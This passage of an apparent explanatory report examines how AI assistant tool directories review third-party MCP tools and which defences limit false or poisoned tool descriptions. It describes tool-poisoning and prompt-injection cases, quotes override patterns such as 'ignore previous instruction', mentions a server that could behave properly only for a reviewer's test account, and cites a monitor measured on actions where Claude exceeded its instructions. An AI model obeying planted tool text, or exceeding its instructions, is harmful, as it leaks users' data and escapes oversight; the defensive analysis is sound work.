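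A program can easily find a missing annotation. Anthropic said in an April 2026 FAQ, since replaced, that missing annotations accounted for 30% of rejections. False annotations are harder to find, because someone has to observe what the tool does. A reviewer with a test account can see whether a tool marked "read-only" changed a record there, but not what the developer's server wrote to its own logs.

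A reviewer can see from a tool's input schema whether it asks for too much data, and from its results whether it returns too much, but neither shows whether the developer keeps the data and sells it. OpenAI requires a privacy policy that states what data the developer collects, why, who receives it and how long the developer keeps it. It also tells developers to collect as little as possible, and to rely on the approximate location that the system shares instead of adding fields for a city or coordinates. Read strictly, this advice conflicts with the MCP specification's own weather example, which has a required `location` field.

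### Bans on steering text

OpenAI's "fair play" rule covers every field the model can read, including titles and annotations. Developers may not use these fields to manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins, for example by telling it to prefer one plugin over the rest. Tool names such as `pick_me`, `best` and `official` are not allowed. A plugin's description may not make unverifiable claims, and a tool's description may not encourage the model to call the tool for requests outside its purpose.

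Anthropic's rules similarly prohibit descriptions that interfere with Claude's use of other tools, promote products, or make Claude call software the user did not request. Both companies ban hidden or encoded instructions. Anthropic also bans text that directs Claude to fetch instructions from an outside source. Otherwise, a developer could submit a harmless description that points to a web page, then rewrite the page after passing review.

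These bans would catch the crudest wording in the selection experiments. For example, calling a tool the most effective and urging the model to use it whenever possible clearly breaks OpenAI's rules. But neither set of rules clearly forbids the claim that a tool is actively maintained, which also attracted extra calls and might be true. A reviewer who removed every phrase that attracts calls would also have to remove useful specifications, which attracted calls about as well as a superlative in Wang's tests.

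Some text is hard to classify even when nobody intends harm. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2026), Li and Gao found an email server whose tool for listing messages contained an instruction, marked "Important", to remove messages from the inbox with a second tool, `mark_email_as_handled`. The developer probably meant to describe a convenient routine, but a user who asked only to see their email could find some of it missing from the inbox.

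### What Anthropic's labels mean

Anthropic automatically scans each submitted server for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. If a listing seems highly useful, Anthropic may then select it for Verified review, which is slower and includes a functional test of each tool. Developers cannot apply for Verified review.

Anthropic chooses connectors for closer review based on usefulness rather than risk. This makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few reviewers, since popular connectors have the most users. But a little-known connector with access to someone's files may never get the closer review. Every connector in the directory can appear as a suggestion in a conversation, whatever its label. Before a user connects a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth.

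Anthropic states that the verification behind its Verified label "isn't a security audit" and does not guarantee how a connector will perform. Once a user adds a connector, its tools run the same way under either label. The main exceptions are extra features available only to Verified listings, such as showing embedded websites inside Claude or using a different server address for each customer.

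A third label, "Custom", marks a connector that the user added by its address and that Anthropic has not reviewed. Servers in the directory use the same technology as those a user adds by hand, so a developer whose server is rejected or removed from the directory can still send people its address.

### What happens with little or no review

The MCP Registry is still in preview, and its maintainers describe their moderation policy as "quite permissive". They remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and leave code scanning to others. One of them, Antanavicius, said in 2025 that the project was deferring code scanning and defences against tool poisoning to later versions, according to the security company Socket. This is a reasonable division of labour if the catalogues that copy the registry's entries do the scanning, but it leaves users who install directly from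 the registry with no scanning at all.

In June and July 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six of the less official registries. Four of these (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) are indexes that link to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub.

| Problem | What they found |
|---|---|
| Dead links | 1,379 entries in the four indexes |
| Deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register | 212 entries |
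| Renamed GitHub accounts whose old names anyone could register | 304 entries |
| Access codes published by mistake | 9 on mcp.so, of which 5 still worked |
| npm packages with nearly identical names | 408 groups, 80.6% of them with different maintainers |

An attacker could take over an entry with a dead link in four steps:

1. A developer deletes their GitHub account, and the index keeps the link.
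2. After 90 days, GitHub lets anyone register the old account name.
3. The attacker registers it and creates a project with the same name as the deleted server.
4. The index now sends users to the attacker's code under the original developer's name.

A renamed account creates a less visible risk, because GitHub redirects the old address and the link seems to work. If someone else registers the old name and recreates the project, GitHub stops redirecting and the link leads to their version. In 139 of the 304 cases, the index also had a newer entry under the developer's new account, so users could easily pick the wrong one.

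The two groups of hijackable entries make up about 1% of the roughly 52,500 entries in the four indexes. Li and Gao showed that the names were available, but did not show that anyone had taken them. The similar npm names could also mislead users, but they may be innocent, since two honest developers can both write a server for the same service.

The leaked GitHub access tokens came from a confusing form on mcp.so. The template for one server had a space for a token, and some developers pasted in their own. Anyone who copied a working token could have changed that developer's public projects. Li and Gao reported the leaks and received no reply from mcp.so, but when they repeated the search they found only one token, which had expired.

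*Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), a more recent survey of where remote servers run, was written by a researcher at OX Security, which sells security products. OX examined 15,465 listings from five registries and found 5,095 different host names. About 117 of these (2.3%) no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and the buyer would receive requests from every assistant still set up to use the old server. About 23 other host names (0.45%) seemed to run on personal computers.

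OX also reports that 15.6% of the host names led to computers outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but it is not a defect in a server, and a German user may prefer a German host.

The directories run by OpenAI and Anthropic do have something like an app store's automated malware scanner, contrary to OX's broader claim that MCP marketplaces have nothing of the kind. The claim fits open registries better.

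Developers give directories access that outside investigators lack. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers listed in the official registry and on Smithery, a commercial host. Only 76 could be reached, and 63 of those required a login to view their tool definitions. An outside scanner could read the definitions of just seven servers and rated them all safe. The sample is small and mostly from one host, but the difficulty is general. Logins protect users' data, but they also keep independent researchers from checking the tools.

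### Why scanning is hard

A scanner that reads descriptions has to separate malicious instructions from the ordinary ones that good documentation contains. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to test how well this works. It looked for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and instruction patterns such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address. They ran it on the 45 attack scenarios from their study of tool poisoning and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

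| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Length | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The pattern check found every attack that the scanner caught. The other two checks added only false alarms. The check for encoded text failed because it looked for two common encodings, and the attacks used a third, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

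The scanner missed the 25 scenarios for several reasons. Some put the harmful text in a tool's results, which a scan of descriptions does not cover. Others presented the instruction as company policy, wrote it in another language or used invisible characters. A longer list of patterns would catch some of these, but attackers can change their wording more easily than directory operators can predict it.

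Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately mentioned another tool on the same server, as in "Use read_text_file instead". Such guidance helps a model choose the right tool, so a strict scanner would penalize developers for writing helpful descriptions.

Harmless tools greatly outnumber malicious ones, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real finds. Suppose a directory scans 10,000 tools, of which 1% are malicious, and the scanner performs as it did in the test.

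- Of the 100 malicious tools, it flags about 44 and misses 56.
- Of the 9,900 harmless tools, it flags about 713.
- Of the 757 flagged tools, 44 are malicious, or about 6%.

In general, if *p* is the share of tools that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious tools the scanner flags and *f* the share of harmless tools it flags, then

share of flagged tools that are malicious = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

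| Malicious tools in the catalogue | Malicious tools flagged | Harmless tools flagged | Share of flagged tools that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 444 | 648 | 41% |
| 1% | 44 | 713 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 719 | 0.6% |

The assumed 1% is close to the share of malicious skills that researchers found in ClawHub's April 2026 snapshot. Poisoned tool descriptions on MCP servers may be much rarer. Li and Gao's scanner found only 18 servers with suspicious descriptions in the four indexes, and most of those were demonstrations published to teach people about the problem. The scanner looked for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for labels such as "important", so it would have missed subtler text.

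Suppose 1% of the tools in a catalogue are malicious and the scanner still catches 44% of them. For half of the flagged tools to be malicious, the scanner would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of harmless tools. A sample of 125 harmless descriptions is too small to measure a rate that low. Even the 7.2% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 4% to 13%.

A weak scanner can still help decide which descriptions people should read first. In the example, reviewers would read 757 descriptions instead of 10,000 and find 44 of the 100 malicious tools. It would be a mistake to treat the other 9,243 as safe, since 56 of them are malicious. It would also be a mistake for a directory to reject everything the scanner flags, because it would remove about 16 harmless tools for every malicious one.

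Shaikh and Montaruli cite a detector called MindGuard, which examines the parts of its context a model attends to when it decides on a tool call. Its reported precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 94–99%. MindGuard needs access to the model's internal workings, so an outside company cannot use it on ChatGPT or Claude. This is less of an obstacle for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have that access to their own models.

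A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, does not carry over from a test to a real catalogue. If a detector catches 95% of malicious tools and flags 5% of harmless ones, 95% of its alarms would be correct in a test with equal numbers of each. In a catalogue of 10,000 tools, 100 of them malicious, it would flag 95 malicious tools and 495 harmless ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. Judging a detector for use in a directory therefore requires knowing how often it flags harmless tools.

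Comparing a tool's description with its code, as DCIChecker does, gives stronger evidence than reading the description alone. But this requires the source code, which directories do not collect for remote servers, and a description can match the code and still be harmful.

Attackers can also lower a detector's success rate by tailoring their text to it. The text from *Spoofing the Toolbox* rarely set off any of the detectors in that study. OpenAI's submission portal shows developers what its automated checks found and lets them correct the text and scan again. Honest developers need this feedback, but an attacker could use it to revise a description until it passed. The identity check helps because an attacker who gets caught has to find another verified name. OpenAI and Anthropic give no error rates for their scanners in their published review rules, and those scanners may be far better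 than the simple one above.

### Redefinition after approval

A review covers a tool as it was at the time, and the developer can later change the definition, the code or both. People often call a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull", but most changes are ordinary maintenance, and a directory that blocked them all would leave users with broken tools.

Suppose the developer of an approved weather plugin for ChatGPT rewrites both the description and the code of `get_weather`. Under OpenAI's current system, which it calls continuous review, the change goes through these steps:

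1. The developer puts the new version on the server. The new code starts to answer calls at once, but ChatGPT still shows the model the old description.
2. OpenAI scans the server daily and compares each tool's definition with the published one. The developer can also request a scan immediately.
3. If the new definition passes the automated checks, it replaces the old one with no further submission.
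4. If it does not pass, OpenAI holds the update and the old description stays in use. The developer can correct the problem or appeal, and automatic updates stop until the appeal ends.

Anthropic handles changes to a connector differently. Its developer simply updates the server, and Anthropic does not require a new submission.

| What changes | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Unavailable until it passes automated checks | Available without resubmission |
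| An existing tool's description, inputs or annotations | Old definition stays in use until the new one passes | New definition takes effect without resubmission |
| Only the server's code | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |
| The server's host | Needs a new plugin and a new review | Existing users stay on the old address until they reconnect |

In July 2026 Anthropic told developers that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up new tools at the next connection. Anthropic's directory policy describes initial and ongoing reviews but gives no schedule. A connector can therefore have a Verified label while offering tools that no reviewer has tested. Developers need a reviewer's approval to change the tool names displayed on the public listing, but not to change the tools themselves.

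Anthropic is stricter with plugins that consist of files. When a developer changes the files, the directory repeats its original validation and security scan. If the new version fails, users continue to get the last one that passed. This works because Anthropic can keep a copy of a file, whereas a remote server runs on the developer's machines. A directory can at least keep a copy of a remote tool's definition, as OpenAI's does.

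OpenAI has changed its approach more than once. According to the forum thread *Process for updating plugins*, the original ChatGPT plugin store removed a plugin if its main description file changed, and the developer had to resubmit it. But ChatGPT fetched the technical list of the plugin's operations for each request, so changes to that list reached users immediately. Later, OpenAI stored every tool definition as a reviewed snapshot. In the thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer asked why a small correction to one description had not appeared in ChatGPT, and a reply signed "Mark G." explained that any change to the text, inputs or list of tools needed a new version and another review.

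Continuous review spares honest developers that wait. It also makes the automated checks more important, because a changed description no longer goes back to the review team unless the checks find something or the developer appeals. False alarms do less harm than they would at admission, since a wrongly flagged tool stays available with its old description, so OpenAI can set the checks to flag changes fairly readily.

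Open registries offer less protection. The official registry does not store tool definitions, so it cannot compare old and new versions of them. Many local servers also update automatically. Li and Gao note that `npx`, a common command for starting npm packages, downloads the newest version each time if the user has asked for the latest one. A developer who adds malicious code can then reach those users the next time they start their assistant.

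### When only the code changes

None of these procedures detects a change in the server's code that leaves the definition unchanged. OpenAI says it keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation". The developer of the weather tool could start saving each user's location, and the daily scan would find the same name, description and inputs. The single line added to `postmark-mcp` was this kind of change.

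Holding back a new description can temporarily make the published one less accurate. If an honest developer changes what a tool does and updates the text to match, the new behaviour starts immediately, but the old text stays until the next successful scan. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the published definition until then.

Directories also don't review a tool's results before they reach the model. That is unavoidable for something like a weather forecast, which has to change every hour, but results are one of the places where an attacker can plant instructions for the model. Checking a tool's definition does not prevent this.

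Monitoring can catch some failures. Anthropic gives developers a health badge and daily figures on errors and usage, which would show when a tool stops working. But a tool that quietly copies emails to an outsider would look healthy, because every call succeeds. OpenAI investigates user reports, but users have to notice a problem before they can report it.

Repeating the functional tests would help catch tools that have become inaccurate or have started to change data they should only read. It would be less reliable against a dishonest developer. OpenAI asks developers to keep the test account they created available for later reviews, so a server could recognise that account and behave properly only for it. Reviewers would learn more by using ordinary accounts that the developer could not identify, although they still would not see what the server does with the data it receives.

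## What limits the damage when a description is false?

Safeguards that operate while an assistant is running can limit what a tool with a false description receives, but they cannot correct the description. A fingerprint or signature on a tool's definition reveals tampering, but not whether the description was false from the start. Isolation and data-flow rules help more because they control what reaches the tool, but they also block legitimate work. In tests reported in *SPA* (2026), data-flow rules cut the share of completed tasks from 53% to 29%. User approval is the most familiar safeguard but, on current evidence, one of the weakest.

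### One request, two tools

Suppose a user has a trusted email tool and a calendar tool they added today. The calendar tool's description is "Adds an event to your calendar." The tool does this but also sends a copy of everything it receives to a data broker. The user asks the assistant to add a hospital appointment from yesterday's email to the calendar.

1. The model calls the email tool, which returns the whole message, including the hospital department and a patient number.
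2. The model calls the calendar tool with a title, a time and some notes from the email.
3. The calendar developer's server saves the event and uploads a copy to the broker.

The assistant has no control over step 3, which happens on the developer's machine. It can only reduce the loss earlier, by limiting what it sends in step 2 or by not making the call.

| Safeguard | Effect on this request | Failure it targets | Main cost |
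|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the definition | None, because the text has not changed | A definition rewritten after approval | Honest updates need a new approval |
| Signed definition | None, because the real developer signed it | An impostor's definition, or tampering on the way | Someone must manage keys and decide which to trust |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The tool cannot open the mailbox itself | Stolen or excessive access | More consent screens |
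| Isolation between tools | The email stays hidden until the user agrees to share it | One tool reading or steering another | Delay and money |
| Data-flow rules | Can block step 2 | Private data reaching the wrong tool | Many honest requests fail |
| User approval | Shows step 2 but not step 3 | An action the user can see is wrong | Interruptions that people stop reading |

### Fingerprints and signatures

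An assistant can use a fingerprint, or hash, to detect changes to a tool's definition after the user approves it. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if even one letter of the text does. The assistant computes a hash of the tool's name, description, input schema and annotations when the user approves the tool, then again each time the server supplies the definition. If the two hashes differ, the assistant blocks the tool or asks the user to approve it again.

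Security products already offer this as "pinning". *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the functions of MCP-Scan, a program that inspects tool definitions before use. Microsoft recommends it to businesses to catch a trusted tool that silently changes its behaviour, according to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026).

A fingerprint of a tool's definition, like a directory's scan, misses a change to the code alone, such as the line that made `postmark-mcp` copy emails. A fingerprint of the whole package would have caught that change, but this works only for software that runs on the user's computer, because a remote server gives the assistant no package to check. Neither fingerprint catches code written to misbehave only after a certain date, because neither the definition nor the code changes.

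Strict pinning also interrupts honest developers, because every routine rewrite of a pinned definition would cause a block or another prompt.

A signature shows who wrote a definition. The developer signs the text with a secret key, and the assistant checks the signature with the matching public key. This could expose a copy published under Postmark's name, if Postmark signed its own definitions and the assistant had Postmark's public key. Signed updates can also go through without a new approval. But a signature would not expose the calendar developer's false description, because that developer wrote it and the signature would be valid.

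### Credentials and MCP's authorisation rules

A tool that acts on a user's account needs a token, a code that the account's provider issues after the user logs in. The token's permissions are called scopes. If the email tool's token allows only reading, a poisoned description in another tool cannot make the model send messages with it. A token that expires in an hour is less useful to a thief than one that lasts a year. Dhamsania warns against servers that load a token at startup and keep it in memory, because nobody can effectively revoke it.

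The calendar tool has no token for the mailbox, so it receives only what the model passes to it. Narrow credentials therefore protect the user's other messages, but not the appointment that the model sends to the tool.

The developer partly determines how narrow a connector's scopes are. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude requests the scopes that the connector lists as required. If the connector lists none, Claude requests all the scopes that its login service publishes, so a careless developer can end up with more access than the connector needs. Disconnecting the connector deletes the token from Anthropic's systems but does not recover data the developer has already received.

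MCP had no authorisation rules at first, and every revision since has added some. The table combines Dhamsania's summary with the protocol's November 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

| Revision | Main change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules | None |
| March 2025 | A framework based on the login standard OAuth 2.1 | Each developer inventing a login system |
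| June 2025 | Requests for a token must name the server it is for | A malicious server obtaining a token meant for another |
| November 2025 | Assistants can identify themselves through a published document, and servers can ask for further permissions as they need them | Unclear identity, and asking for every permission at the start |
| July 2026 | Assistants must check which login service sent a reply, if the reply names one | An attacker's login service posing as another |

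The July revision also discourages an older way for assistants to register with login services, but keeps it available for compatibility (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation says an assistant's credentials must stay tied to the login service that issued them, so the assistant cannot reuse them with another.

These rules establish which server a token is for and who issued it. The assistant's maker still has to decide which servers to trust, how broad a permission to request and when to ask the user. The rules also don't cover what a server does with data it receives legitimately, which is the problem with the calendar tool.

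The July revision also gave developers and assistants' makers more security work. It removed sessions, the lasting connections between an assistant and a server, so a server must now check every request separately. Work that spans several calls relies on "handles", strings that identify its current state. Kale warns that handles appear in the conversation, where an attacker could use planted text to steal or replace them, so the server must confirm who is presenting a handle. The assistant's maker must also restrict the interactive panels that servers can now display, since a panel may include a malicious script.

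Many servers have yet to adopt even the older rules: most of those that Padilla tested did not use OAuth.

### Keeping tools apart

An isolated design gives each tool its own context instead of a shared one. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built a system in which a central "hub" receives the user's request and picks a tool. Each tool runs in a separate "spoke" with its own copy of the model and its own memory. Spokes can exchange data only through the hub, and only if the user agrees.

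One test of IsolateGPT closely resembles the calendar case. The user gave a health tool personal details, including recent heart surgery, to book a doctor's appointment, then asked for a flight to Paris. The flight tool's description included a request for any personal information the model had already recorded. Without isolation, the model put the heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma into a field called `other_info`. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission before sharing anything. The user refused, so the flight tool had to request the missing details.

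IsolateGPT completed tasks as accurately as the same system without isolation. It scored 95% on tasks where tools had to work together and 100% on other tasks that used tools. The main drawback was that tasks took longer.

| Type of request | Number | Without isolation | With IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One tool | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
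| Several tools | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several tools working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Wu and colleagues report that the delay from IsolateGPT was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests. That figure makes the design look better than it is, because 42 of the 103 requests used no tool. The test also granted permission automatically, so the times exclude the seconds a person would spend reading each question. On a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. Faster and cheaper models would reduce both the delay and the expense in absolute terms.

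A similar measure for MCP, asking the user before data moves from one server to another, caused a smaller loss of function than full separation would. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time when nothing separated the servers. Asking the user cut this by 48%, to about 32% if the reduction is relative, and lowered task completion from 94.2% to 87.4%.

IsolateGPT still trusts what developers write. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, showed that a malicious description could make its hub leave an honest tool out of the plan. Their own system, ACE, handles a request in three stages:

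1. A model writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, before it sees any tool description. For the appointment, this might be "read email, then add event".
2. A second stage matches each step to an installed tool and checks the plan against rules on data.
3. ACE runs each tool in a separate container, a sealed environment with only the privileges the tool needs.

ACE never lets a model read a tool's results, so it stopped all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in those results. It completed 75.2% of the tasks with the best combination of models, and between 47.2% and 67.8% when one model handled both planning stages. Most failures came from matching a step to the wrong tool or to none. ACE would also struggle with the hospital email unless the email tool returned the date in a separate field, because no model could read the message to find it.

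The container can stop step 3 if the tool doesn't need the internet. A calendar tool that stores events in a file on the user's computer can run in a container without a network connection, which would prevent the upload whatever the description claimed. An online calendar can't run this way because it needs the connection to work. ACE also takes each tool's list of required privileges from the tool's developer, so somebody still has to ask why a local calendar needs network access.

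### Rules on where data may go

Data-flow rules attach a label to each piece of data and limit which tools may receive it. In an example from the ACE paper, a plan would load bank details labelled "financial" and pass them to an email tool cleared only for "personal" data. ACE rejects the plan before any tool runs.

The same rule could protect the hospital email. If the user labelled it "medical" and cleared the new calendar tool only for "personal" data, the assistant would block step 2. But the user asked for this transfer, and to get the appointment into the calendar they would have to raise the tool's clearance, which would let the upload go ahead. A finer rule might release only the date and time, so that the broker receives an event called "Appointment" without the department or the patient number. ACE depends on the user to label every source, and it cannot detect a leak of unlabelled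 data.

Another design, CaMeL, also protects against instructions planted in the email itself. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model plans the work from the user's request, and a second model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text. A program tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call. In the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL stopped nearly all planted instructions and completed about as many tasks as before.

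This protection requires better documentation than most tools have. CaMeL's first model must write a program that handles a tool's results before it has seen any, so the documentation must specify their format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add this information to the tool descriptions in both of its benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues found that MCP descriptions often lack it too.

The *SPA* results, also on AgentDojo, show what strict rules can cost. SPA plans a task before it reads any tool results.

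| | Without data-flow rules | With data-flow rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Successful attacks, of 949 | 4 | 0 |
| Trials in which the plan reached execution | about 81% | about 37% |

The plan-first design had already stopped nearly every attack, so the rules prevented only four more, and they reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. About 53% of trials ended when a check rejected the plan, typically because the plan used text from an untrusted source in a call to a more trusted tool, such as putting a date from an email into a calendar. Real users may also want rules that keep data private, a benefit that counting planted attacks measures poorly.

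Labels also spread. Once the assistant has read the hospital email, anything it produces from that context may contain medical data, so a cautious system labels all of it "medical". Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measure this "label creep" as

loss = tool calls that introduce or run under a high-sensitivity label / all tool calls

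If a single agent makes ten calls and the third reads the hospital email, calls three to ten all count, so the loss is eight of the ten calls, or 0.8. A later request for the weather would carry the medical label and might fail.

Gregory and colleagues simulated systems that divide work among several agents to see how much a better layout could help. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing all messages through a central agent raised the loss by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the loss, as did adding agents. However, adding agents quickly increases the number of links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

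The simulation used no language model, so its figures describe the layouts and do not predict a real assistant's performance. Its main conclusion, that layout can slow the spread but not stop it, holds for any system in which labels only accumulate. The system also needs a safe way to remove a label, for example from a bare date and time.

### Approval by the user

An approval prompt can help only if it appears, and that often depends on the tool's annotations, because an assistant may run a tool labelled "read-only" without asking. Suppose the calendar server also offers `find_free_time`, which is labelled read-only but uploads the user's schedule. An assistant that relies on the label would run the tool without a prompt, and the user would never see the call.

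That label is true in a narrow sense, since uploading a copy changes nothing in the calendar. The "open-world" label is supposed to show that a tool contacts outsiders, but a dishonest developer can set it to false. Model Context Protocol's maintainers suggest rules such as blocking open-world tools once a conversation has included private data. The false label would defeat that rule unless the assistant checked it against other evidence. The maintainers recommend network controls and sandboxes where guarantees are needed.

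Users of the coding assistant Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine commands.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. During each session, one ordinary prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that repetition reduces attention.

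The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the gap is large, and it is consistent with behavior in ordinary use, where 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands.

Users seem to pay more attention to a single question about a whole task than to many questions about its parts. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for a single permission. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect disagreement about the work, not concern about safety.

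Anthropic is replacing many prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. This "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version and gives its error rates:

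| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | Missed 5.7% |

The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tools' results or Claude's explanations, so text planted in a result cannot influence it directly. A separate program scans the results and warns Claude about suspicious text.

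Neither a careful person nor the classifier would be likely to stop the calendar call, because the user asked for an event and the call adds one. Someone who read the full arguments might remove the patient number from the notes, which would reduce the loss, but the upload in step 3 never appears in a prompt.

### Which layers lack protection

Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 13 MCP defences with 49 kinds of attack, which they grouped by the part of the system best placed to stop each one. They judged from each defence's design which attacks it could address, and did not test any of the defences.

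| Part of the system | Highest coverage by a single defence |
|---|---|
| Model | 44% |
| Assistant | 38% |
| Software that connects the assistant to servers | 36% |
| Server | 50% |
| Network connection | 50% |
| Registry and software supply | 100%, but disputed within the survey |

The network connection is the least protected layer, since ten of the 13 defences cover none of the attacks on it. For the calendar request, however, weak defences in the assistant are more serious, because that is the last point at which anyone can withhold the email. Rules on data, separation of tools and approval prompts all belong in the assistant.

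The survey's registry figure is unreliable. The survey describes registries both as one of the best-protected layers and as a persistent gap. Its summary lists a product called ToolHive as covering every registry attack, but its detailed table lists ToolHive as covering none.

In that detailed table, 11 of the 13 defence products address tool poisoning, four address tools that collect more data than they need, and none addresses promotional or deceptive descriptions. A scanner can search for planted instructions, but a description such as "Adds an event to your calendar" contains nothing suspicious, even when it is false.

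### How a test can overstate a defence

In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their earlier experiment on poisoned MCP tools and found several ways that how researchers count can make a defence look effective.

The experiment's records listed different defences, but none of them changed what the models received. Across 168 groups of runs, the prompts and outputs were identical whichever defence was listed, so the results can't be used to compare the defences.

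The scoring was also circular, because the grading program could record a successful attack only if the run was labelled as containing poisoned tool text. In 58 of the 70 runs recorded as attacks or attempted attacks, the model had done exactly what the user authorised. A defence that deleted the poisoned text could therefore seem to eliminate attacks even if the model's behaviour didn't change. Ahmed and Abbas propose testing for this by changing only the label, while keeping the model's behaviour fixed, and checking whether the score changes.

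Failed runs are another source of error. Of 180 distinct requests, 84 produced no valid tool call to assess, including all 45 requests to one of the four models. Counting those failures as resistance would have given that model a perfect security record. The experiment's size was also misleading, because its 10,200 runs were exact repeats of the 180 requests, which came from only 15 tasks.

The same questions apply to other safeguards whose results look stronger. SPA's rules reduced successful attacks to zero, but that figure means little without the task completion rate, which was 29%, because an assistant that refused every request would also block every attack. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 planted attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. However, the average success rate without auto mode was already 0.09%, so there were almost no successful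 attacks for the classifier to prevent.

A limit of ACE's perfect score that matters more for false descriptions is that InjecAgent counts an attack as successful only if the assistant calls one of the attacker's tools that the user did not ask for. The user did ask for the calendar tool, so the secret upload would count as a safe run.

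## Who is responsible when a tool the model chose causes a loss?

When a third-party tool overcharges a user or hides what it does with their data, the tool's developer is the clearest target for a claim. A claim against OpenAI or Anthropic is possible but much less certain, because their terms disclaim most responsibility for third-party tools and whether choosing a tool makes an assistant's maker liable is still an open legal question. The EU's new product liability rules start on 9 December 2026, but they don't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy.

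### One booking, two losses

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel room for one night. The user has connected three booking tools from the directory, and the model picks one. The tool reports a price of $120 but charges $180 to a card the user has saved with the booking company. The company also keeps the user's reason for travel and uses it for marketing, which its privacy policy doesn't mention.

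Because OpenAI and Anthropic run their own directories, the user could blame the same company for listing the tool and for choosing it.

An overcharge can also have other causes, which would point to a different party.

| What happened | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| The tool returned $120 and charged $180 | The developer |
| The tool returned $180 and the model told the user $120 | The assistant |
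| The model requested two nights instead of one | The assistant, or an unclear tool description |

The record of the call and its result would usually settle this, but the two companies hold it, and the user may never have seen it. The rest of this section assumes the first cause.

The charge probably also broke the directory's rules. OpenAI lets plugins sell physical goods but not hotel rooms, and customers must generally pay on the developer's own website. Anthropic excludes software that makes financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic has agreed in writing. Either company could remove the tool, but that would not refund the $60.

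### What developers promise, and to whom

Developers make most of their written promises to the platform. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), a developer may use the data in a request only to respond to it or to comply with the law, and may not collect more personal data than it reasonably needs for its disclosed purposes. Using a user's reason for travel in marketing breaks both rules. Anthropic's directory terms require developers to have and follow a privacy policy that accurately describes what they collect, use and share.

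The user is not a party to these agreements and normally cannot sue to enforce them. The platforms are better protected, because developers agree to cover the platforms' losses from claims about a tool. If the user sued OpenAI over the booking, OpenAI could try to recover the cost from the developer, but it would recover little if the developer had no money.

The user's best contract claim comes from the booking. If the company offered the room at $120 and the user accepted, the company owes the user a refund of the other $60. The secrecy of the user's reason for travel is harder to value, since the user paid nothing extra for it.

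### What users accept

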